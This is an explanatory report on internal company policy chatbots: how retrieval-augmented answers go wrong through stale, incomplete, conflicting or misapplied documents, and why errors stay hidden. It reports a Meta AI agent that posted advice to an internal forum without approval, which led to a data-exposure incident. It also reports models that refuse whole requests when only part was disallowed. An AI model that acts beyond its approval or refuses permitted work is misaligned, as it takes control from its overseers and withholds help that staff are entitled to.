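# Internal company policy chatbots: how wrong answers arise, come to light and lead to withdrawal

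## What an internal policy chatbot does, and what is known about its failures

A policy chatbot answers staff questions using their organisation's rules and procedures. An employee types a question, such as how much notice to give before parental leave, and within seconds receives a short written reply, usually with a reference to the source document. Employers use these tools for questions about leave, expenses, conduct, security and travel. Without one, staff search the intranet or write to the human resources (HR) desk and wait for a reply.

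Employers build internal policy chatbots mainly to relieve HR staff of routine questions. In *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, IBM reports that its assistant, AskHR, which runs on software IBM sells, gives staff access to 7,000 policy pages, "contains" 94% of common questions and helped to cut HR operating costs by 40% over four years. Containment normally counts the questions that never reach a person, whether or not the answer was right. IBM's later account, *AskHR*, is more open about the difficulties of the change. Soon after launch, IBM shut its global HR email address and phone line and told 21,000 first-line managers that they could get support only through the chatbot. Over the following year, satisfaction fell to −35 on a scale from −100 to +100. It later rose to +74, after IBM had automated more tasks, added generative AI and made it quicker to reach a human expert. Neither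 account gives the share of answers that were correct.

### From question to answer

Older workplace chatbots picked out the key words in a question and returned the prepared answer that best matched them. Newer ones write a new answer each time using a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely sequences of words.

In 2023 the UK's Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities (DLUHC) gave six colleagues from different divisions six weeks to improve any process they chose. DLUHC's *Our first Innovation Squad* (2023) describes how they chose HR information, which staff found hard to locate, and built two chatbots. One, HR Harry, gave answers that people had written in advance. The other used OpenAI and Microsoft services to generate answers from the department's HR handbook. In its slides, *Introducing Innovation Squads*, the team wrote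 that HR Harry offered "total control over the content" and said of the AI version: "Cannot control responses, but can optimize them."

That November, DLUHC (2023) described retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the method that ties a language model to an employer's own documents. Software first finds passages in a document collection, and a language model then writes an answer from them. *Ask Ops Chatbot*, a December 2024 transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives a fuller first-hand description of the steps. It covers the design of another British government tool, an internal prototype for HR questions.

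Before anyone asked a question, the Ask Ops developers copied every page and attachment from two government intranets, 1,101 files in all, and software cut the documents into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model then turned each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The index consists of these lists, which are similar for chunks on similar subjects.

When an employee asks a question, the software turns it into numbers in the same way and retrieves the chunks whose numbers lie closest. Many systems add a reranking step, in which another model compares the retrieved chunks with the question, reorders them and passes on only the best. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) included this step in a test system modelled on industry practice in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Closeness here means similarity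 of subject. A page that gives a notice period of 30 days and one that gives 60 will probably score about the same on a question about notice, because almost every other word is identical.

The language model receives the question, the chosen chunks and a set of standing instructions. DSIT instructs the model on how to handle guidance that conflicts or dates from different years, and to report that it found nothing if the index holds no answer. Declining to answer because sources or confidence are insufficient is called abstention. DSIT also added a calculator because language models were weak at sums such as leave entitlement after a career break. The chatbot lists the documents it used below its answer, and DSIT expects the employee, who asked because they did not know the rule, to do the last check by opening them.

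A RAG model is meant to answer only from the documents it is given, but it does not always do so. Leung and colleagues recorded answers in which the model drew on its training instead of the documents, and others in which it answered although the documents did not contain the answer. DLUHC therefore overstated the case when it wrote that a RAG model "will only provide responses based on that information source".

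It is unclear what became of DLUHC's AI chatbot. HR Harry went to the HR department as a finished product in 2023, but the AI version stayed in a test environment, and the team described it in slides as "not production ready". By November 2023 the team had tested both with users and brought in a content designer, and it planned to study the ten most common types of HR enquiry. The department appears not to have announced a launch or a withdrawal since. In June 2026 the November 2023 post was still the only one under the HR tag on the digital blog of DLUHC, which had by then become the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government.

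Other public records do not settle the matter. In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that the ministry had rolled out Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, to the whole department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The question was about drafting legislation and policy, so the reply is weak evidence that Copilot replaced the HR chatbot. A missing transparency record would prove little, because the UK government requires records for tools that deal directly with citizens or significantly influence decisions about people, and a staff chatbot may do neither. Ask Ops has also moved slowly. A September 2026 copy of DSIT's project page in the government web archive, *Providing government employees with AI-powered HR guidance and support*, still lists the tool as in early testing, with 265 staff.

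### What makes a policy answer correct

A correct policy answer is current, complete and applicable to the employee who asked. It must give the rule in force on the date that matters to the employee and include every condition that would change what they do, such as a form, a deadline or a manager's approval. The rule must also cover the employee's country, contract and grade.

It can be hard to determine which rules apply to the employee asking. The Ask Ops index holds guidance from both the Cabinet Office and a smaller digital unit whose own rules sometimes take precedence, and the developers had to write that order of precedence into the model's instructions. One of DSIT's sample questions is from someone with seven years' service and a six-month career break who wants to know their leave entitlement. Policy pages don't contain those personal details, so the employee has to supply them.

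Groundedness is a narrower property, meaning only that the retrieved documents support what the answer says. An answer can be fully grounded in a page that is out of date or applies only to staff in another country. The most important errors are materially wrong answers, which would lead an employee who followed them to break a rule, lose an entitlement or cause a loss. A wrong deadline would count as a material error, but a misspelt form name rarely would.

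The example company, an invented employer, has a chatbot that gives 2,000 answers a week, of which 2%, or 40, are materially wrong. Each answer saves the company $10, and each materially wrong one costs it $500. The chatbot therefore saves $20,000 a week (2,000 × $10) and loses $20,000 (40 × $500), so it only breaks even. At any error rate above 2%, it loses money.

The company then raises the notice that employees must give before parental leave from 30 days to 60. HR publishes a new page, but nobody removes the old one from the index. The old page is now a stale document, a superseded policy text that the chatbot can still find and answer from. Suppose an employee wants leave from 1 September and asks how much notice to give. The chatbot finds the old page, answers 30 days and cites the page accurately, so the employee plans to apply on 2 August. The real deadline was 3 July. Parental leave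 accounts for 1% of questions, or 20 a week, so the old page can cause up to 20 wrong answers a week until someone notices.

The 2% is an assumption and may be too low. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) includes an audit of 1,000 real exchanges with the chatbots of an unnamed "Company M", which may serve staff, customers or both. The chatbots answered 9.4% of questions involving one policy incorrectly, compared with 29.0% of those involving several, which made up almost half of the sample. The overall error rate was 17.4%. This is not a reliable estimate of the typical rate for policy chatbots, because the counts are not limited to material errors and the study uses the audit only to motivate its main experiments. The gap between single-policy and multi-policy questions is more useful, because a real question about leave can involve rules on notice, length of service and pay at once.

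### What the evidence can support

Few real cases are available to compare with the invented one. As of early December 2026, no public account appears to name a private employer that withdrew an internal policy chatbot because its answers were wrong. This is weak evidence that such withdrawals are rare, because internal failures do not easily become public.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definitions. At the example company, the employee who missed the July deadline might assume they had misread the policy. HR might grant an exception without recording it. If, purely for illustration, half of the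 cases at each filter passed it, fewer than 2 in 100 would reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues judge that dramatic, consumer-facing harms are the most likely to get through, and that slow, diffuse harms that the organisation has reasons to keep quiet about are among the least likely.

Reporting laws make little information about these failures public. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but it does not require the authorities to publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of frontier AI developers and to far more serious events. A wrong answer about leave would normally fall outside all three laws. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator,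 but its incidents come from databases that rely on media coverage, so it cannot include failures that no journalist reported.

The evidence that does exist varies a good deal in strength. The table ranks it from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official audit | How the tool performed, what managers knew and what they did about it | Rare, and mostly confined to public bodies |
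| Company's own account | How the tool works, what its builders think went wrong and what they changed | The company chooses which facts and figures to publish |
| Press report with documents or repeatable tests | That particular wrong answers occurred, and when | Gives examples, not an error rate |
| Anonymous or vendor story | That a kind of failure is plausible and worth testing for | Nobody outside can confirm that it happened |

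The order is not absolute. A company knows its own system best, but company accounts often leave out accuracy. IBM's, for example, give figures for cost and satisfaction but not for accuracy. An account that admits failure deserves more trust than one that reports success, because the company gains less from telling it. Red Hat, a software company, has described an internal assistant that kept recommending the wrong slide decks, some of them outdated, though that tool did not answer questions about company policy. Uber has written about testing Genie, an internal assistant for its engineers. A journalist's saved transcript can outweigh a company's denial that its chatbot gave a wrong answer. Many people learned about New York City's MyCity chatbot from press coverage. Fortune (2024) reported that MyCity, a public tool, was telling businesses to break the law.

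Press reports are less reliable on what happened next. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three repositories of publicly reported AI incidents and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. They caution that a report of a restriction or commitment does not show that anyone carried it out, or that it worked. The same caution applies to headlines about an employer having "pulled" a chatbot.

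Anonymous stories of chatbot failures are easy to find, many of them on pages that promote a product. GenAI Systems Lab's *How Stale Documents Made a Compliance Chatbot Confidently Wrong* tells what it calls "a real story" about a mid-sized financial firm whose internal chatbot answered from an old trading policy for three weeks, until someone made a trade that broke the new rules. The investigation supposedly cost more than the AI project's budget for the year. The page gives no name, date or document, and ends by inviting readers to try the publisher's training platform. Wonderchat, a chatbot vendor, reports that the failure its support team sees most often is an answer drawn correctly from an archived policy. Sarangdhar (2026), in *Why Your Internal AI Assistant Gives Wrong Answers*, describes a sales representative at an unnamed firm who receives an outdated answer about data retention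 from a document retired 14 months earlier.

The three stories may be similar because they describe the same failure or because they make the same sales pitch. The mechanism is credible because DSIT, which was not selling a remedy, listed data going out of date among the three main risks of its own prototype. The stories don't show how often this happens or what it costs.

Public chatbots that answer questions about rules are the best available substitute for the missing internal cases. Many use the same retrieval and generation steps, and an outdated page can cause wrong answers in both. But any journalist or customer can question a public chatbot and save the reply, while only staff can question an internal one, and they may have no reason to doubt the answer.

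## How a policy chatbot comes to give a wrong answer

A wrong answer can start in an organisation's documents, in the search that selects passages from them, or in the writing of the reply. Each stage can use only what the previous one passed on. A language model that receives only the old parental leave page has no information about the change to the notice period, however capable it is.

Leung and colleagues divide RAG errors into 16 types. Three arise when software cuts documents into chunks, three in retrieval, two in reranking and eight in generation, when the model writes the answer. They deliberately leave out faults in the documents. An employer cannot ignore such faults, because different people write and revise company policies at different times, and often nobody is responsible for the whole collection.

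### Stale documents

The example company's old and new parental leave pages are almost identical apart from the notice period, so retrieval may return either or both.

In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) tested how RAG copes with near-copies of this kind. One of their collections held 355 dated versions of five amended UK Acts of Parliament, with 547 questions about them. Ordinary RAG answered 21% to 26% of the questions correctly, depending on the language model. The researchers' own system, which works out which version a question concerns and searches only that one, answered 68% to 75%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a staff chatbot, because many of the questions were about versions or what had changed between them. But the underlying weakness is the same, because a date or version number has very little effect on the list of numbers that represents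 a passage's meaning.

Simple labelling fixes much of the problem. In a second collection, of software documentation, tagging each chunk with its document and version and filtering on those tags raised one model's accuracy from about 40% to about 85%. Deleting every old page would be simpler, but it can cause other errors, because an employee disputing last year's expenses claim needs last year's limit.

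When a model is given an outdated passage, it often follows it, even if it could have answered correctly without it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 facts that official sources had reversed, in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They asked each model about these facts without any documents, kept the questions it answered correctly, and then added one outdated document. In a comparison with about 50 questions per model, the document turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones. An explicit instruction to follow the document raised these shares to 66% and 75%. The models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials but were much worse at recognizing when a document should no longer be followed.

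A policy chatbot normally runs under an instruction of that kind because its purpose is to answer from the employer's documents. It is also more exposed to error than the models in the experiment, which could already give the right answer. No general-purpose model has built-in information about how much notice a particular employer requires, so a chatbot that is given only the old page has nothing to contradict it.

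Publication dates help less than one might expect. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old text with two different current dates, one before the guidance lapsed and one after. Changing the date alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also said when the old text stopped applying, one of the two larger models switched its answer in all 50 cases, and the other did so in 47 or 50, depending on how the prompt presented the date. The old leave page would therefore be much safer with a line such as "replaced on 1 June" than with only a publication date. The standing instructions in DSIT's Ask Ops on guidance from different years may have a limited effect if the pages carry only publication dates.

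A chatbot can still answer wrongly when it retrieves the new page alongside the old one. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built questions from facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. They told the models the current date and when each document was last modified, and asked them to prefer the most recent information. Adding an outdated passage to a correct one still cut performance by at least 20%, on a scale that penalises wrong answers and treats an admission of uncertainty as neutral. Models given only outdated passages did worse than models given no useful passages. Without useful passages, the models tended to admit that they did not know, while an outdated passage led them to answer confidently and wrongly.

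A smaller experiment had a milder result. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uploaded 100 documents in two versions, one with some answers replaced, and asked 200 questions about the altered passages. Altered text reached the model for 85% of these questions, but the wrong value appeared in only 3.5% of answers. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 61.0%. With a reranker choosing the passages, it fell more, from 62.5% to 51.0%, mainly because the model declined to answer more often.

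The results may differ because the replacement answers in this experiment were artificial, and Zahweh and colleagues suggest that the model could reject them as implausible. A notice period of 30 days is plausible and used to be correct at the example company, so the less reassuring experiments are probably the better guide. Zahweh and colleagues also had a model compare each new document with the existing ones before admitting it. The pairs of passages it missed were typically identical except for one name or number, a difference the model detected but treated as immaterial. Two versions of a leave page can differ in the same way. Newer models may do better, since all of these experiments used models that were small or have since been overtaken by stronger ones.

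### Missing and incomplete pages

Suppose the example company has a page on leave for birth parents but none for adoptive parents. When an adoptive parent asks about notice, the chatbot retrieves the closest match, the birth-parent page, and describes a rule that does not cover them. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) reports this pattern in a system that answers questions about public AI laws and policies, not company rules. Some test questions concerned developments that the system's document collection did not yet include, which could lead to confident but wrong answers based on partly related texts.

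An incomplete page is harder to notice, because it does answer the question. In Thoughtworks' *When chatbots mislead*, an employee of the technology consultancy describes deciding to apply for a sabbatical after 18 years at the firm. The employee used the company's internal AI knowledge tool to read the Sabbatical Policy, followed the process it described, obtained the approvals and submitted the request. They learned only afterwards that they had to wait another 60 days. The advance-notice rule was in a broader global leave policy, and the North America Sabbatical Policy page did not mention it.

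The tool had reported the regional page correctly, so a groundedness check would have passed its answer. Opening the source, the last check that DSIT expects of its own staff, would have led the employee to the same incomplete page. The approvals did not reveal the notice rule in time either. The answer was still materially wrong, because an employee who followed it would break that rule. To catch this kind of error, someone has to compare the answer with everything that applies to the employee, not only with its source.

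The employee argues that the tool did its job and the content was at fault, which is only partly convincing. Better retrieval could have helped only if the tool's index included the global leave policy. In that case, the tool should ideally have found that policy too, and Leung and colleagues would call the failure a missed retrieval. In one of their examples, a question is about two companies, but all the top-ranked chunks are about only one of them. It is unclear from the post whether the index included the policy, and the post does not reproduce the tool's answer. It is also one person's account on the website of a firm that advises others on building such systems. But it is more credible than the anonymous stories that vendors tell, because it exposes a gap in the firm's own policies.

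### Documents in conflict

Two policies can contradict each other while both are in force. At the example company, the travel policy might require a director to approve all flights, while the expenses policy leaves the decision to the line manager. A chatbot that retrieves only the expenses policy gives a clear, well-sourced answer that leads the employee to break the travel policy.

In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in real personnel policies. They count two clauses as contradictory only if both can apply to the same situation and no single course of action can satisfy both. Different leave rules for faculty and temporary staff do not conflict, because they never apply to the same person. HR departments miss contradictions because there are so many pairs of clauses to compare. One collection had 1,755 clauses, or more than 1.5 million possible pairs.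 The researchers used language models to propose and vote on suspicious pairs, then checked the shortlist by hand. They confirmed three contradictions in 43 regulations and policies at the University of South Florida, two in 27 volumes of US Defense Department rules for civilian staff, and none in 100 documents from a local government body.

Some of these conflicts would matter more than others. One university policy requires staff to report discrimination on the Equal Opportunity Report Form, while another requires the Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form. An employee who used the wrong form would probably lose little. A more serious conflict concerns staff without permanent status. One regulation lets the university dismiss them at any time and gives them no right to file a grievance, while another lets them file one if the university has misapplied a regulation. A chatbot that retrieved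 only the first could lead a dismissed employee to give up a complaint they were entitled to make.

The five confirmed cases are a minimum. When Sami and colleagues planted contradictions in the local government documents, the models found only 55% to 59% of those that spanned two documents. According to *Policy Central* (2026), a system in use for police policy did about as well, detecting 61.5% of 26 conflicts in one department's library of about 84 documents. Human experts still had to confirm which pairs really conflicted.

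Comparing pages two at a time also misses conflicts that depend on a third page. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) calls these conditional contradictions. Suppose one page requires employees to book travel through a portal and another requires contractors to book by email. These rules are compatible until a third page reclassifies contractors as employees for travel purposes.

How a chatbot should respond when its sources differ depends on why they differ. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts classify the search results for 458 general questions by type of conflict. In 62 cases some results were out of date, and the right response was to prefer the recent ones. Chatbots should combine results that concern different situations, and summarise both sides neutrally when experts or studies disagree. The models tested often chose the wrong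 kind of response, though they improved when the prompt asked them to reason about the type of conflict first.

A neutral summary is little use to an employee who needs to know whose signature to get. When two rules in force contradict each other, the people responsible for them have to decide which one applies. Until they do, a chatbot should do no more than report both. Choosing the newest text isn't safe either. In the invented company collection built for *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the newest text on a subject is sometimes a Slack message with the wrong figure.

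### Passages that apply to other staff

A policy chatbot can give a wrong answer from a page that is current, complete and free of contradictions if the page doesn't apply to the employee asking. For example, an employee in Dublin might ask how much carer's leave they can take and get an answer from the page for London.

Software can cause this error when it splits a document into chunks. A policy often names the staff it covers once, at the top, and sets out the rules in later paragraphs. The chunk containing a rule then no longer shows which staff it applies to. Sami and colleagues give the example of a clause that requires a supervisor to approve all requests, which on its own could concern leave, overtime or purchasing. Leung and colleagues call this loss of context a context mismatch. It was the main error in 207 of the 832 wrong answers in their English-language test. Only missed retrieval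 was more common, with 229.

The University of South Florida's rules show how easily software confuses staff groups. Twelve of its regulations cover faculty and 13 cover other staff. When Sami and colleagues used similarity to search for possible contradictions, 15.4% of the proposed pairs crossed from one employee group to another, although such pairs cannot conflict. A first screening by a language model raised that share to 19.8% instead of lowering it. Nearly all of the false alarms across groups disappeared once a model could read the clauses around each rule. After a sentence describing what it does and whom it covers was added to each clause, the right clause appeared in the top 20 results for 98% of planted contradictions, up from 74%.

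The same thing happens with public rules. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, some questions about one country's AI policy retrieved passages from another country's, because governments borrow each other's wording. The model could then attribute the foreign rule to the country in the question. A model can make the same mistake without a misleading passage. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) tested models' recall of figures such as the income limit for Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and found that some wrong answers were correct for a different state.

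An assistant that remembers past conversations can also apply the wrong rule by relying on an exception made for someone else. *CAGE-1* (2026) includes an invented HR case in which the assistant has an outdated leave page, a memory of an exception made for a different employee, and a stricter rule for the current employee's location. Its designers expect the assistant to apply the current local rule, disregard the remembered exception and refer any request for a new exception to a person.

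### Errors in the written answer

A model can be given the right passages and still write a wrong answer. Leung and colleagues identify eight ways this happens. The table gives an invented policy example of each and the number of the 832 wrong answers in which it was the main error.

| Generation error | Example in a policy chatbot | Times the main error |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to abstain | No page mentions study leave, and the chatbot replies that the company does not offer it | 6 |
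| Fabricated content | The chatbot tells the employee to attach a form that does not exist | 34 |
| Overreliance on training | The chatbot gives a notice period common at other firms | 4 |
| Incomplete answer | The chatbot gives the deadline but omits the manager's approval | 17 |
| Misinterpretation | The passage covers parental and carer's leave, and the chatbot swaps their notice periods | 178 |
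| Contextual misalignment | The employee asks how to appeal against a rejected claim, and the chatbot explains how to submit one | 14 |
| Chronological inconsistency | The chatbot treats a rule that starts next January as already in force | 3 |
| Numerical error | The employee has 12 days' leave and takes 5, and the chatbot calculates that 8 remain | 16 |

These eight types account for 272 of the 832 errors, and the other 560 began in chunking, retrieval or reranking. Fabrication accounts for only about 4%. The counts are rough because a language model assigned the types, and its labels matched those of human experts on only about 40% of the answers that both classified. The questions were also about business, legal and medical texts, not staff policies. Even so, an employer that guards only against fabricated answers would probably miss most of the wrong ones.

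A reader can catch an invented detail by opening the source, because the form in the chatbot's answer will not be there. The employee at Thoughtworks could not have caught the error this way. Even when the source would expose the error, readers have little reason to check it if the rest of the answer is accurate. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a model asked to summarise a patient's medical history added a history of Parkinson's disease, although the record described the patient as previously healthy.

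Failure to abstain is probably much more common than the figure of 6 suggests. Leung and colleagues assign each error to the earliest stage that went wrong, so they count many unjustified answers in other categories. For example, a model was asked which stock exchange a company was listed on. The documents did not contain the answer, but an irrelevant passage mentioned New York, and the model answered with the New York Stock Exchange. The researchers count this as a reranking error, although the model should have declined to answer. Stuhlmann and colleagues saw a similar tendency in a stripped-down version of their system, where about 88% of failures on questions about software changes were confident wrong answers rather than abstentions.

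A policy chatbot is most likely to give a wrong answer when its documents contain something close to an answer. Instructions and confidence thresholds can make a model decline to answer more often, but developers also need questions that test whether it does. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built around internal company documents, includes questions whose only correct response is that the information is not available.

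Better retrieval does not fix the errors a model makes when writing its answer. Leung and colleagues changed how their software split documents and passed more chunks to the model, which reduced total errors from 832 to 534. But generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, and fabrications rose from 34 to 53. Some of these errors may have been hidden by earlier failures, and the model may also have had more material to misread.

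### Questions that involve several policies

A chatbot that applies every rule correctly in isolation can still give a wrong answer when a question involves several. In the audit of Company M's chatbots, 47.6% of exchanges involved more than one policy, and these exchanges produced 79.3% of all errors.

*Beyond Single-Policy*, a June 2026 study by researchers at Fudan University and Meituan, a Chinese online services company, attempted to reproduce the effect under controlled conditions. Its "policies" are rules about what a chatbot may and may not say, not the leave and expenses rules that a policy chatbot explains. An internal chatbot has to follow both kinds. An employer might allow its chatbot to explain sick pay but require it to send questions about an individual's diagnosis to occupational health. An employee who mentions a diagnosis while asking about sick pay then needs an answer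 about the pay and a referral to occupational health about the diagnosis.

The study's test method, COPAL, first breaks each written rule into the situation that triggers it, the part of the answer it governs and what it requires. It then looks for rules that a single realistic question could trigger together. One rule may permit part of an answer while another forbids the rest. Other combinations may require the chatbot to verify something before it answers, to disclose some details and withhold others, or to stop and refer the matter elsewhere. A language model writes questions around these combinations, and COPAL pairs each question with a list of what the answer must include and avoid.

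That list makes the marking more reliable. On 200 answers, an automatic judge with the list agreed with human markers 80.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 56.5% when the judge had to work out the right answer from the full set of rules, because it then faced the same difficulty as the chatbot.

The researchers put 900 questions about 30 invented companies to nine language models, which answered 33.1% incorrectly. For five of the models, they also split each question into simpler ones that each involved a single policy. These models got 2.4% to 4.2% of the simpler questions wrong, compared with 15.9% to 49.3% when they had to apply the same policies together.

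The gap is too large to come from separate small errors adding up. Nearly all the questions involved two or three rules. If a model got each rule wrong 4.2% of the time, independently of the others, it would fail on about 12% of three-rule questions (1 − 0.958³), but every model did worse than that. Question length does not explain the gap either, since the shortest and longest quarters of the questions had almost the same error rate. When the researchers combined several rules that did not affect one another, the models failed only 1.3% of the time.

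The difficulty therefore comes from how the rules interact. In most of the errors, a model either gave the information it should have given but failed to hold back the rest, or refused the whole request when part of it was allowed. For seven of the nine models, the hardest questions were those that required a check before the answer. A chatbot at the example company would make this kind of error if it explained how to claim a relocation allowance before confirming that the employee's grade qualifies for one.

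The researchers also tried the method on three public chatbots run by US cities, none of which is an internal tool or answers questions about company policy. They asked each one 30 questions. Tampa's chatbot gave 13 wrong answers, Denver's 15 and Seabrook's 16, for a total of 44 out of 90.

These percentages do not estimate how often staff receive wrong answers, because the companies were invented and COPAL is designed to find difficult questions. When the researchers had a model write questions from the same rules without COPAL's guidance, the error rate on two test models was 4.0%, compared with 31.9% for the full method. The automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that humans identified, which biases the measured rates downward. Developers have also released stronger models since the test. The comparison between single and combined policies is more reliable than the rates themselves,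 because the researchers tested both with the same models and judge.

COPAL gives each model the complete list of rules, which suggests that real policy chatbots have a harder task. They have to find every relevant rule before they can combine them, and the chatbot's answer at Thoughtworks left out the second rule.

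## How wrong answers come to light

The Thoughtworks employee discovered only after submitting the sabbatical request that the chatbot's answer had left out the notice rule. Nothing about the answer had looked wrong before then. Many wrong policy answers probably stay hidden for longer, because the people who receive them usually have no reason to doubt them.

### Why errors stay hidden

People mostly ask a policy chatbot about rules they don't know, so they have nothing to compare its answers with. An employee who doesn't know that parental leave now requires 60 days' notice, for example, cannot tell from the answer alone that the chatbot has given the wrong notice period. Programmers who use a coding assistant can spot errors more easily, because faulty code often fails as soon as they run it.

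A wrong answer also looks like a right one, because a language model writes both equally fluently and a policy chatbot normally cites a source for both. An employee at the example company who opened the cited page would find the old 30-day rule there and become more confident in the wrong answer.

The harm from a wrong answer may appear weeks later. Suppose the employee who wants leave from 1 September asks the chatbot on 14 June. They apply seven weeks later, on 2 August, and HR tells them they are late. In that time the chatbot could give the same wrong answer up to 140 times (7 weeks × 20 a week), at a cost of up to $70,000. Colleagues whose leave starts sooner would be affected by the new rule earlier, but HR would see each case as a single late application. HR can trace the error to the chatbot only if someone asks where the employee got the date.

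Many employees do not check the output of AI tools. According to Desmarais (2025), the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in a survey completed in January 2025. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

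These figures count everyone who has ever done so, and the 66% includes people who skipped a single check, so they do not support Desmarais's summary that most employees don't fact-check AI results before using them. The survey also covers all AI use at work, and more employees used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). Staff may check an official tool even less, because its answers appear to come from the employer.

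Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, ran a smaller survey of just over 1,000 employed US adults. In CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026), 35% of them say they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Both surveys rely on what people admit, so the true figures could well be higher.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed nearly 10,000 real conversations from January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output...*. In about 12% of them, Claude produced a finished item such as a document or a piece of code. According to Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, users in these conversations were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than users in the rest, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

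The differences are small, and a conversation log doesn't show whether someone checked the result afterwards. A short answer about leave also isn't quite a finished document. But the larger drop is in checking for omissions. The Thoughtworks answer needed that kind of check, because what it said was accurate but it left out a rule.

### What feedback buttons miss

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer, but few people press them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from an internal coding assistant at Google. The 372 developers in their sample rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges with it, or 0.6%. Of their about 6,300 conversations, 2% contained a rating.

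At that rate, the example company would receive 12 ratings a week on its 2,000 answers. If employees rated wrong answers as often as right ones, the 40 materially wrong answers would get about one rating a month (40 × 0.6% = 0.24 a week). Wrong answers based on the old parental leave page, up to 20 a week, would get about one rating every eight weeks. By then the chatbot would have given around 167 wrong answers from that page, and that rating might well be positive.

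Ratings can be misleading as well as rare. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of conversations with Claude, cautions that users choose whether to rate an answer and may do so more often when it is notably helpful or notably bad. Nam and colleagues add that a user can be frustrated by a correct answer and satisfied with a plausible wrong one. At the example company, an employee might give a thumbs-up to an answer that states the old 30-day rule, while a colleague who is correctly told that their claim is too late might give a thumbs-down.

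HR can't tell from a thumbs-down which rule the answer got wrong. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites earlier research in which users' ratings and short comments were sparse, noisy and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting the answer.

To get more information from users' follow-up messages, Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each one. It found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of exchanges, 13 times as many as had a rating. Nearly all of these were negative. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels matched the model's 75% of the time.

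This method would probably help less with a policy chatbot. It needs a follow-up message, and a third of the conversations at Google had none. Someone who asks about a notice period and gets a clear answer has little reason to write again. Conversations with a negative tone were also the longest, averaging about ten exchanges, whereas an employee who believes a wrong answer may leave after one exchange.

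Journalists found errors in New York City's MyCity chatbot by testing it, which outsiders can't do with an internal tool. Errors in internal tools therefore come to light mainly when they cause harm, when staff notice and report them, or when someone inspects the tool.

Four cases illustrate these routes, though none is purely about company policy. Meta's internal tool gave technical advice, and Amazon Q was a commercial product that Amazon's own staff examined. The US drug regulator's internal assistant supported scientific and office work, and the chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs helped clinicians write notes. The cases show how large organisations find out about bad answers from AI tools, but not how often policy answers are wrong.

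### Harm that triggers an incident

In March 2026 wrong advice from an internal AI tool caused a serious security incident at Meta. The tool was an agent, meaning it could take actions as well as answer questions. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked the agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, a technology news outlet that saw Meta's incident report and internal messages.

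An employee at Meta followed incorrect advice from an AI agent. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that, for nearly two hours, engineers could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

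The error came to light because of its consequences. Meta ended the exposure within two hours, so someone there must have noticed it by then, and the public learned of it several days later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) dates the incident to 18 March, but press reports at the time place it in the previous week.

Meta replied, in effect, that a person could have given the same bad advice. Its spokesperson told another news outlet, The Verge, "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a ..." The spokesperson also pointed out that a footer identified the post as automated, and that the engineer who acted on it could have prevented the incident by making other checks.

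The reply is partly right. Colleagues do give each other bad advice, and this advice did no damage until someone followed it. But a colleague who was unsure might have tested the advice first or admitted the doubt. A chatbot can also mislead more people than a colleague usually would, because it can repeat an error to everyone who asks. The footer did not prevent the incident, so there is reason to doubt that a similar warning under a policy answer would help much.

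A policy chatbot can cause serious harm just by answering, but its wrong answers are less likely to be discovered quickly when they concern leave than when they concern data security. Large companies have staff and alarms to detect unauthorised access to data, but few have anything similar for missed leave deadlines. If a chatbot wrongly told an employee that they could share a customer file through an open link, the resulting harm would probably expose the error fairly quickly, whereas an employee who claims less leave than they are entitled to may never find out.

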